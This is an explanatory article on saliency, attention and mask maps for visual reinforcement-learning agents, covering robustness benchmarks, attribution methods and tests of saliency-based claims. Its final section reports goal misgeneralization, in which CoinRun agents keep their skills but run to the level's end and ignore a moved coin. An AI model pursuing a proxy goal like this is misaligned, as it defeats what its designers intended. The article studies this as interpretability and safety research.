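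| Return holds | Return holds | The agent neither needs the floor's motion nor suffers from new textures |

A robot striding quickly over tiles that barely move is an unfamiliar combination, even if each part is familiar, so a fall in return could still come from the agent being disrupted by an unusual image. How the agent's actions change can help tell whether it uses the tiles to estimate its speed. If it does, slow tiles should make it act as it does when it is really walking slowly, whereas disruption has no particular reason to produce that change. The same test works for shadows, with the robot's shadow redrawn to match a different posture.

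Neither Grigsby and Qi nor Hansen and Wang ran such a test. Their results show that crop-trained agents are not robust to new scenery, but they don't show how much those agents used the scenery they trained with.

A spatial attention map would be a poor substitute for this experiment, because a response to the floor can look the same on the map whether it supplies the speed or contributes nothing useful.

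### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark is still in use, and scores have risen a lot. The table shows several agents' mean returns in Walker Walk under strong colour changes and both kinds of video.

| Agent | Scores from | Colours | Video, floor kept | Video, floor replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Hansen and Wang | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| SODA | Hansen and Wang | 692 | 768 | 381 |
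| DrQ | Almuzairee and colleagues | 265 | 390 | 36 |
| SADA | Almuzairee and colleagues | 825 | 791 | 270 |
| DrQ | Wang and colleagues | 520 | 682 | 121 |
| SGQN | Wang and colleagues | 780 | 865 | 739 |
| T2RD | Wang and colleagues | 849 | 821 | 444 |

DrQ shifts its training images by a few pixels, much as Grigsby and Qi's crop agent does. Hansen and Wang's SODA trains the encoder to give similar outputs for altered and unaltered versions of an image, while the policy learns only from unaltered ones. SGQN uses saliency maps during training to exclude pixels that seem irrelevant. T2RD splits the encoder's output into one part meant for the task and another meant for appearance, and gives the policy only the first.

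Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. DrQ scores 390 with easy videos in one paper and 682 in another, a larger difference than between many competing methods, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. However, agents that train only with small shifts or crops consistently do very badly when a video replaces the floor as well, with returns between 36 and 121.

Newer methods have nearly closed this gap for the walker. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports a return of 920 with the floor replaced, compared with 110 for DrQ. So the floor's motion is not necessary for walking well, though a particular agent may still benefit from it. This robustness does not extend to every task. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, the same method earned only 490, while an older method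 earned 910.

Researchers now also test more kinds of change. *VIGOR* (October 2026) uses seven categories of visual distraction at two levels of difficulty, for 14 test settings on Control Suite tasks. In *KAGE-Bench*, the effect depended heavily on the distractor. Adding other characters from 27 designs did not hurt one agent's performance. Another agent's success fell by 92% when seven shapes identical to its own figure were added, though it still covered most of the distance. An encoder that responds strongly to anything shaped like the agent could produce a focused map in the training scene and still leave the policy unable to distinguish the figure it controls when copies appear.

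Some papers now show maps from altered scenes, as Grigsby and Qi did. Wang and colleagues show attention maps for T2RD in the standard scene, with random colours and with both kinds of video, and conclude that it finds the relevant regions regardless of the background. Yet T2RD's return in Walker Walk falls from 821 to 444 when the video also covers the floor. If its maps stay on the walker there too, even a focused map from the altered scene does not guarantee a high return. Wang and colleagues show no such maps for SGQN, which had a return of 739 in that setting, so we can't tell whether the maps could have been used to identify the more robust agent.

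### Two policies, one map

In one study of robot arms, no map of the encoder could have distinguished a fragile policy from a more robust one. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of 14 image encoders that others had trained on large collections of pictures or videos. They then trained policies on top of the encoders to imitate demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as picking up an object or closing a box. The policies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the question about scenery is the same.

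The study compared policies that read a summary of the whole image with policies that had a built-in attention layer to weight its parts. In the standard scenes, the average success rate was 63.1% without the attention layer and 66.4% with it. The researchers then changed the lighting or gave the tabletop one of 30 new textures, some with vivid patterns. Under these changes, the attention layer improved results on nearly every task, sometimes up to threefold.

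Half of the 14 encoders were convolutional networks, for which one could compute ordinary spatial attention maps. Because the encoder's weights were fixed, each image would give the same map for both policies, whether it showed the old tabletop or a new one. The policies differed in robustness only because their later layers used the encoder's output differently.

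## Do maps that use the agent's output say more?

To distinguish policies that share an encoder, a map has to take the agent's output into account. One way is to change the image and record how the action or value changes, or to calculate the effect a small change would have. Another is to build the agent so that it uses the map to compute its output.

### The gradient at each pixel

The gradient maps that Zagoruyko and Komodakis transferred between classifiers have the formula J = ∂L/∂x, where x is the image and L is the classification loss. Computing this loss requires the correct label, and an agent has no label for the right action. Researchers therefore usually differentiate one of its outputs, y, such as the score of the chosen action or the critic's estimate:

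G(i, j) = |∂y / ∂x(i, j)|

The network first processes the image as usual. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then works back from y to the pixels. In Walker Walk the action consists of six numbers, so a full account takes six backward passes, plus one for the critic. Each pass gives a separate value for each of the 63,504 numbers in the observation. This keeps the three stacked frames separate and avoids the trails seen in activation maps.

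Rescaling a channel and its reading weights has no effect on this map, because the output stays the same for every image. The same repair works inside the network if one multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In the earlier two-channel example, that gradient is simply the reading weight:

| Network | Robot: activation × gradient | Background: activation × gradient |
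|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Robot channel enlarged | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Background channel enlarged | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |

The softmax map gave the robot 50%, 99% and 1% in these three networks, although the networks behave identically. The product gives the right answer in all three because (c·A) × (g/c) = A·g for any scale c, where g is the gradient. A channel that responds strongly but has reading weights of zero also disappears from the product map.

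However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. The joint command in the previous section was tanh(2r + 3b − 3). With posture r = 0 and a floor response of b = 2, the command is 0.995 and its gradient with respect to b is only 0.03, so the floor looks almost irrelevant. Yet restoring the training floor (b = 1) would reduce the command to 0.

The same map would have been a useful warning on the training floor. With r = 0.5 and b = 1, the product of value and gradient is 1.26 for the floor and 0.42 for the posture. The agent gets no information from the floor there, but the large product correctly shows that the command would change if b did. The map can't show whether gravel would change b.

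In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues found gradient maps of game-playing agents generally poor and hard to interpret. They explained that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so a pixel may get a high value because of a speckle pattern that no game would display.

### Grad-CAM on a policy

Grad-CAM, one of the methods that Heo and colleagues manipulated, works at one convolutional layer. For a policy, y can be the score of the chosen action. The method averages the gradient over each channel and uses the result as that channel's weight:

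w_c = (1/HW) Σ_(i,j) ∂y/∂A_c(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · A_c(i, j) )

Multiplying a channel by a constant divides its weight w_c by the same constant, so rescaling doesn't change this map either. But the map has the same grid as the layer's spatial attention map, so it is just as coarse.

The averaging causes a less obvious problem. Suppose one channel responds to the ball, its grid has only a left and a right cell, and the paddle follows the ball:

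paddle speed = A(right) − A(left)

The gradients are +1 and −1, so their average is zero and the Grad-CAM map is dark, although the action depends only on the ball. Many image classifiers average each channel over all positions before their final layer. This makes the gradient the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. The Walker Walk encoder has separate weights for each position, and an agent usually needs them because where an object is matters as much as what it is. Multiplying activation by gradient at each position avoids the cancellation.

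The ReLU also removes regions that count against the chosen action, so an enemy on the left that makes moving left less attractive would be missing from the map for "left".

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues measured larger changes by blurring the image around one point and running the agent again. If I is the current frame, B a blurred copy of it and M a soft spot centred on the point, the altered frame is

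I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

with all multiplications done pixel by pixel. Let u_a be the score of action a before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and V the critic's estimate. The map's values at that point are

policy map = ½ Σ_a (u_a(I) − u_a(I′))²

critic map = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

They repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered frames for an 80-by-80-pixel image. The method gives the policy and the critic separate maps even when they share all their filters, which an activation map can't do.

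Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents they had built with a known weakness. They added a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that showed which action a strong player would choose, and trained agents to predict that action. Control agents saw random hints instead. Both kinds of agent scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games.

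Thirty-one students then watched two of the agents play Breakout. Without maps, 48% thought the agent that relied on the hints was more robust, and 35% chose the control agent. With maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on the hints, and 58% chose the control agent. The hints were an easy case, though, because they sat in one small place and were not duplicated elsewhere in the game.

A patch-by-patch map can miss information that is spread out or repeated. If the walker estimates its speed from the sliding floor tiles, it can still use the rest of the floor when one patch is blurred. The action may hardly change, so the whole floor may look dark on the map. Blurring also has no effect on a patch of plain colour, and it alters a checkerboard much more than a smooth surface.

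Memory can hide a dependence in the same way. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map showed almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable course and had overfitted to its opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and their agents have memory. An agent that had tracked the ball for many frames could lose sight of it in one without changing its action. The map therefore shows only that the agent didn't need to see the ball in that frame. Later researchers tested such claims by changing the games.

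They also tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the memory vector by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. As they point out, the agent may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

The formula for the policy map is flawed because it can give a nonzero value when the agent's action probabilities haven't changed. For example, if a blur raises the scores of two actions from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, the map's value is 1, but the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The formula also squares the effects, so a region with a tenth of the effect of another is only a hundredth as bright.

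### Removing whole objects

In 2018, Iyer and colleagues proposed masking objects instead of patches in Atari games. The idea is to find an object on the screen, paint over it with the background colour and record the change in the estimated value Q of the chosen action:

effect of object = Q(with object) − Q(without object)

The result is one number per object, which is easier to read than a map of bright pixels. The number's sign also shows whether the object raised or lowered the estimate. The method needs a program that finds the objects, and if the agent takes stacked frames as input, the object has to be removed from every frame in the stack. Removing an object can also produce a screen that never occurs in the game, such as one without the player's own paddle.

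The method has a more basic limitation for claims about scenery. It scores a floor or a row of clouds only if someone lists it as an object, so it cannot detect a dependence that nobody suspected.

Researchers can also add an object to the agent's images. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* describes a test in the submarine game Seaquest, in which the researchers drew an extra fish into the images but not into the game. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened in training. The agent turned towards the fish and fired, then turned back and fired again when the fish didn't disappear. This is direct evidence that the agent's action depends on the fish.

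### Attention inside the agent

The Seaquest agent has built-in attention. A convolutional network with a memory turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key K and a value V. A second memory issues four queries based on the previous step, before it receives the new frame. For each query q,

score(i, j) = Σ_l q_l · K_l(i, j)

weight = softmax of the scores over all positions

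answer_c = Σ_(i,j) weight(i, j) · V_c(i, j)

All information from the frame reaches the policy through these weights and answers. The researchers tested whether the small weights mattered by setting every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero. Scores in four games did not drop noticeably, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the agent didn't rely on many faint contributions added together.

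This kind of map can sometimes show that an agent checks an empty place. In Ms. Pac-Man, the weights ran along the corridors ahead of the player, where the agent seemed to be checking for ghosts. Activation maps can miss this, as in the earlier empty-path example. Blurring also misses it, because an empty corridor still looks empty when blurred.

The same paper also tested something very close to a spatial attention map as a working part of an agent. One variant computed its weights from the length of each cell's key (the square root of its summed squared activations) instead of using queries. Across seven games, this agent's median score was 275% of the human level, compared with 541% for the agent with queries. It did worse in six games and better in Seaquest. Selecting the cells with the strongest response was evidently a poorer way to find useful information than using queries from the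 agent's memory.

A weight near zero still doesn't prove that the pixels under the cell are irrelevant, because each cell combines information from its surroundings. With the published filter sizes, a cell covers 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame. The network's memory passes information to neighbouring cells at each step, so this area widens by 16 pixels for every step back in time. Ten steps back, it is 196 pixels across, which is wider than the screen. A bright cell could therefore contain information about an object that was somewhere else a moment ago.

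A large weight doesn't prove importance either, since the value it multiplies may be small or later layers may ignore it.

### Two maps of one agent

In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers compared the built-in weights with the same agent's blur maps. The policy's blur map matched the weights for one query, and the critic's matched the weights for another query that extended further ahead. This agreement supports both methods, at least in the scene they show.

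*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, a master's thesis, rebuilt the same design, trained it until it played the racing game Enduro well, and found the opposite. The built-in weights stayed mostly in the same places from frame to frame, and the strongest ones moved least. The policy's blur map followed the oncoming cars and the bends in the road, while the critic's concentrated on the score.

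The attention map and the blur map may both be right. A fixed weight on a patch of road lets the agent notice every car that crosses it, because the car changes the value in that cell. Blurring the car then changes the action, so the blur map follows the car. The original paper reports such spots in several games and calls them "trip wires".

The network's memory could also have carried information about the cars to the bright cells. That can't be the whole explanation, because a second design in the thesis also had mostly static weights in Enduro and Pac-Man, even though its image network had no such memory. The colours may also exaggerate the pattern, since each query's map was coloured on its own scale, from its lowest value to its highest.

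The blur map shows that this agent's action changes when a car is blurred. This is better evidence of what the action depends on than the built-in weights, which alone might have led someone to conclude that the agent ignores the traffic.

### Agents that learn a mask

Some agents apply a learned mask to the image or to its features. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, put a small network in front of the encoder. It gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the encoder receives the image multiplied by these numbers:

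encoder input = x × M(x)

The mask network has three convolutional layers and adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameters. It learns from the critic's errors alone, without labels marking the robot's pixels. During training, the researchers alter the images strongly, so irrelevant pixels keep changing while the value the critic must predict stays the same, and hiding those pixels makes the critic's task easier.

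As with filters that only the critic trains, the mask could therefore neglect a detail that only the policy needs.

Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without changing the best action or its value, and argue that an agent can safely mask such pixels. Masking one of them is safe, but masking many together may not be. If a single pixel of the checkerboard floor changes, the rest of the floor still shows the walker's speed, so every floor pixel may count as a distraction even if the floor as a whole is informative.

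SGQN, which did well in the walker tests with video backgrounds, uses masks differently. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute the gradient of the critic's estimate Q with respect to the image and keep only the pixels with the highest values, often just 2% to 5% of them. This gives a mask M of zeros and ones. They then add a penalty to the critic's loss:

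penalty = (Q(x, a) − Q(x × M, a))²

The penalty pushes the critic to give the same estimate with or without the other pixels. A second task trains the encoder to predict the mask from an altered image. The table shows the returns when a video replaced both the background and the floor.

| Training | Walker Walk | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 122 | 126 |
| Penalty only | 344 | 362 |
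| Mask prediction only | 226 | 375 |
| Both (SGQN) | 739 | 747 |

These returns are strong evidence that the training method makes agents more robust, but only indirect evidence that the maps are correct, because the agent receives the whole image when it acts, including the background. Bertoin and colleagues also report that SGQN's gradient maps are sharper than those of other agents, but this is expected because training rewarded the critic for depending on a small set of pixels. The method assumes that the maps made early in training are reasonably good. If they highlighted a shadow, the penalty could strengthen the critic's dependence on it.

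Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, apply the mask to features inside the agent. The agent's first layers use filters with a stride equal to their width, so the filters don't overlap. Each cell therefore covers its own patch of the image, and the enlarged mask lines up with the image. A softmax gives each cell a weight, and the agent multiplies the cell's features by that weight before passing them to ordinary layers with overlapping filters. Across 57 Atari games, the agent scored about the same as a similar agent whose early filters overlap.

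Pham and Cangelosi judged the masks by eye, noting that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists, and found them clear and accurate in every game, regardless of the agent's score. But if a weak agent's mask looks as convincing as a strong agent's, a convincing mask is poor evidence that the agent uses the information well. They also mention SSINet, an earlier design by Shi and colleagues that trains a decoder to produce the mask.

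Masks can also come from recorded play. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to predict a player's next action and another to select the features the first one needs. They filled the hidden parts with features from a random moment of play. This avoids the artificial look of a black patch and pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1.

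Without a penalty on its size, the mask let all the features through, because extra information never hurt the prediction. The researchers therefore capped its size, for example at an average of 5% of the features, so a small bright area doesn't show that the player used only a small area. The network also learns from recordings, so its mask shows what helps to predict the player's action, which may not be what the player used to choose it.

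### What a zero in the mask guarantees

If a mask multiplies a pixel by exactly zero, and the mask itself doesn't depend on that pixel, the pixel cannot affect the action. This is a stronger guarantee than any map of activations or gradients provides, but either condition can fail.

MaDi's mask comes from a sigmoid, so its values lie strictly between 0 and 1. A background pixel with a value of 200 and a mask of 0.05 still enters the encoder as 10, and a filter with large weights can amplify it. Grooten and colleagues also tried masks of only zeros and ones but found them harder to train. Pham and Cangelosi's softmax weights never reach zero either. Since they add up to one, a distractor that takes 30% of the weight reduces all the other weights by 30%, which changes how strongly the ball's features reach the later layers.

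Even a perfect zero can let information through if the network computes the mask from the same image. Suppose the first pixel is 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and the second pixel is always 1. Let the mask be

M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 1 − x₁

The encoder then receives 0 for the first pixel and 1 − x₁ for the second. The mask hides the obstacle completely, but the second pixel still shows whether it is there. Similarly, the outline of a mask around a robot shows the robot's posture even if every pixel inside it is black. MaDi's mask network has only three convolutional layers, so a pixel can affect only nearby parts of the mask, but a moving distractor could still change the mask's shape around the robot.

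A simple test is to change only the pixels that the mask marks as irrelevant, let the agent recompute its mask, and compare the actions. If the actions differ, those pixels still have an effect.

### A benchmark on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods that alter the image and measure the agent's response. It leaves out activation maps and gradients, so its results don't show how those methods compare. The agents were deep Q-networks trained on four games. These networks estimate a value Q for each action and choose the action with the highest value.

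The five methods were:

- **Occlusion:** cover a small square with one colour and record the drop in Q.
- **Blur:** the method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- **SARFA:** alter a patch, then combine the drop in the chosen action's probability with a measure of how the other actions' probabilities shift among themselves.
- **RISE:** cover the image with many random masks, and average the masks weighted by the resulting Q.
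- **LIME:** divide the image into segments, delete different combinations and fit a simple model to the results.

The first test replaced the agent's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the agent learned should then change a lot. The blur map changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer affects the decision most directly. Using black circles instead of blur hardly helped, but measuring only the chosen action instead of all actions helped a lot, which suggests that the problem was the formula rather than the blurring.

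In the second test, the researchers started from a fully altered screen and restored 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output should recover quickly. They tracked Q and the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the state's general value. The table shows the average output during restoration over 1,000 Pac-Man states, with Q divided by its value for the full screen.

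| Output, and what covers the screen | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME (Quickshift) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.49 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Q, random noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.44 | −0.22 |

No method did well consistently. On black screens, occlusion was best for Q and SARFA was best for the advantage. With random noise, only RISE beat a random map for Q, and in two other games the random map beat every method for the advantage. The spread between states was often as large as the average, so small differences in the table mean little.

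The colour of the occluding squares greatly affected the scores. When Huber and colleagues made the occlusion maps with grey squares instead of black ones, the score for Q with random noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while the score with black fell from 3.08 to 0.32. An occlusion map evidently shows how the agent responds to one kind of change to the image, and another kind gives a different ranking of regions.

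A score of 3.08 is odd because it means the agent's value estimates for partly black screens were, on average, about three times those for the full screen. The agent never saw such images in training, so its estimates for them may not be sensible. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on the same kind of test they later used to compare the methods, so the scores probably make all five look better than they are.

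The difference between Q and the advantage is easier to interpret. None of the inspected SARFA maps highlighted the game score, but maps from the other methods regularly did. Like the on-screen clock in the earlier example, the score can affect the estimated value without affecting the choice of action, so a map of Q may highlight the scoreboard even if the action doesn't depend on the score.

### Costs and claims

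The table shows which of the three claims (response, dependence or robustness) each method gives evidence about. None of the maps gives direct evidence about robustness. The times come from Huber and colleagues' tests on a single graphics card.

| Method | What it uses | Cost | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial attention map | Activations of one layer | One forward pass | Response |
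| Input gradient | Gradient of one output at each pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Dependence, for tiny changes |
| Activation × gradient, Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one layer | One forward and one backward pass | Dependence, at the layer's resolution |
| Blur or occlusion | Change in output for each altered patch | Hundreds of passes or more; under 1 to 23 seconds | Dependence, for that kind of alteration |
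| RISE, LIME | Outputs for many random combinations | 500 to 3,000 passes; up to 5 seconds for RISE and 34 for LIME | Dependence, including some joint effects |
| Object masking | Change in output for each object removed | One pass per object, plus a way to find objects | Dependence on the listed objects |
| Built-in attention | Weights that the agent itself applies | No extra passes, but a specially built agent | Dependence, if small weights prove dispensable |
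| Mask applied while acting (MaDi) | Learned mask on the image | 0.2% more parameters | Dependence, with a guarantee only for exact zeros in a fixed mask |
| Mask used in training (SGQN) | Gradient of Q, turned into zeros and ones | About 25% more parameters, and extra gradients in training | Dependence; the returns, not the mask, show robustness |

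## What happened when claims based on saliency maps were tested by changing the game?

A saliency map marks a region of the image, and a person has to explain what the agent does with that region. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers arrive at such explanations and how often they test them. They then tested three explanations by changing the game. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them.

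### Forty-six claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. The maps came from gradients, blurring, object masking or built-in attention. All 46 claims treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. One explanation was that an agent in the racing game Enduro recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and gets ready for the next race.

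Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Two were by Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. When they added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the left, and it kept doing so when they inverted the triangle of enemy ships, although this no longer worked. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. In several observed games, the agent died mostly of suffocation.

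Each of the three tests supported its claim, but this is weak evidence about the other 43 claims, because researchers may be less likely to publish a claim that failed its test. The count of three tests may be slightly too low, since the survey doesn't list the test with the extra fish in Seaquest.

### A claim that can fail

Some of the claims are hard to refute by experiment. Atrey and colleagues give the example of the claim that an agent playing Seaquest shot at a diver it "misunderstood as an enemy". An agent that shoots at anything in front of it would behave the same way, and it is unclear what observation would show that no misunderstanding took place.

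They recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The caption about the walking robot could be rewritten like this:

the body is bright and the floor is dark ⟹ the agent has learned a representation of the body that does not depend on the floor, resulting in the same stride on any floor

A single experiment can now refute the claim. Grigsby and Qi's very similar agent had a return of 31 on new floors, which is strong evidence against it. The middle part of the claim is still hard to test because nobody can observe a representation directly, so the test relies mostly on the predicted behaviour.

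### Why change the game and not the pixels?

Blurring and masking produce screens that the game would never draw, so the agent's output for them may mean little. Blurring the ball also doesn't show what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else.

Atrey and colleagues therefore change the state of the game, such as the positions of the bricks, and let the game draw the picture as usual. They do this with ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games with adjustable states. They sort interventions by what changes:

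| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise that fools the network |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

The cleanest test of a claim is a semantics-preserving change to the game. For example, a claim about tunnels in general should also hold for a mirrored tunnel. A "fat-hand" change makes the result hard to interpret because it also alters something else that matters.

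For their own tests, they trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They made gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps, and measured each object's saliency as the average within a box around it.

### The tunnel in Breakout

A well-known Breakout strategy is to open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can hit them from above. Many people have described agents as aiming for such tunnels, and the gap in the bricks was bright in the saliency maps of Atrey and colleagues. If the agent recognises tunnels, the bright area should follow the gap when the bricks move.

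The tunnel's saliency fell when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and rose when they shifted them to the right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, also changed the tunnel's saliency. The saliency evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

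This is good evidence against a general response to tunnels. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at one, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the ball went. An agent could have learned to aim at a tunnel only where it usually digs. Counting how often the ball enters the gap at each position would test this directly.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright in the maps as the player's own figure. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route sees the same scores at the same places. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent uses the score as a guide to its route, and tested this by changing the displayed number in four ways:

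- **Reset:** set it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** replace it with a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** keep it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- **Falling:** start it at 3,000 and lower it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged 50 runs of each over the first 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, typically because it died earlier, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

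| Displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Falling | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

These correlations are weak. Even at 0.274, the change in saliency accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the change in reward. The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the one for the fixed score is insignificant. Part of the positive correlation may also come from the method. After a death, the researchers set saliency to zero and stopped adding reward, so both fell below their normal values together.

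Atrey and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour can't be inferred from saliency alone, since the agent played at quite different levels while saliency stayed nearly the same. But the experiment does support the narrower point that the agent's actions depended on the score, as the bright region suggested, because the agent played worse when only the displayed score changed.

Steady saliency also doesn't mean that the maps were wrong, since an agent that always reads the score may respond to it just as strongly when it is false. The maps could not show how the agent used the score, or how badly a false one would hurt its performance. The drop in reward doesn't establish how the agent used the score either, because an unfamiliar number, such as 3,000 at the start of a game, could disrupt an agent that gets no useful information from the score.

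### Enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each of the five enemies' distance from the player with its saliency. They then moved enemies closer or further away. If the claim were true, saliency would rise as distance fell, so the correlations should be negative.

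| Map | Correlations in ordinary play | Correlations after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

(The table leaves out one published value for object masking, −0.298, which looks like a misprint for −0.030 because its p-value is 0.35.)

The researchers found no substantial correlation. The blur maps showed a weak correlation in ordinary play, in the predicted direction for all five enemies, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distances themselves. Something else probably caused it, perhaps a tendency for enemies to come close in certain parts of the board. The evidence from moving the enemies is limited, because four of the five had smaller samples and a weak effect could have gone unnoticed.

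As with the tunnel, the researchers changed the game but measured the effect on the saliency map. They did not test whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, which it may do even if the enemies' saliency does not rise.

### What carries over to activation maps?

Atrey and colleagues did not test spatial attention maps, and their correlations don't carry over to them. In the tunnel test, an activation map would probably behave quite differently from a saliency map, because a convolutional layer's response moves with the bricks. Any highlight at the tunnel would move with the tunnel, whether or not the policy used it.

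The other two tests would also reveal little. The digits of the score have sharp edges whatever the number is, so they would probably stay bright on the map. In the last convolutional layer of the usual Atari network, each cell depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels in an 84 by 84 image. The activation over an enemy can therefore depend on the player only if both are in the same patch, even if later layers calculate the distance between them accurately.

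Testing a claim based on an activation map requires changing the game and measuring the agent's actions or return. Checking only whether the highlight stays on the right object isn't enough.

The warning about explanations still applies to activation maps. These maps are computed without the agent's output, so explanations based on them need at least as much testing as those in the survey.

### A prediction that held

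Sometimes a heat map does lead to a prediction that an experiment confirms. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent has to dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end. Their maps show how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributes to the critic's estimate V:

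contribution = A × (average gradient of V as the activations grow from 0 to A)

This is similar to multiplying activation by gradient, but it accounts for how the gradient may change as the activations grow. The researchers then grouped the channels into a few features. One responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

If the agent uses the first feature to avoid buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills intact. The researchers removed each feature by editing the weights the next layer applies to it, which was roughly the same as setting that layer's weights for one channel to zero. They tested every version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in failure, by cause.

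| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures caused by buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold, while other failures hardly changed. The second edit was almost as precise. It also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but that may be because enemies can change direction. The researchers predicted a specific kind of failure and then produced it, which supports a map much more strongly than a plausible explanation of why a region is bright.

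The success doesn't extend to plain activation maps. Hilton and colleagues also tried grouping the channels by activation alone, but grouping them by contribution usually picked out more important features. They explain that contributions also reflect whether a response matters to the output.

The last row of the table comes from a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. There, the original agent failed far more often than the edited agent did with visible ones. The edit caused only about 40% of the increase in failures that invisibility did, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the maps had not shown. Repeating the edit raised this figure to about 50% at most without harming other skills.

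### The coin and the wall

In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

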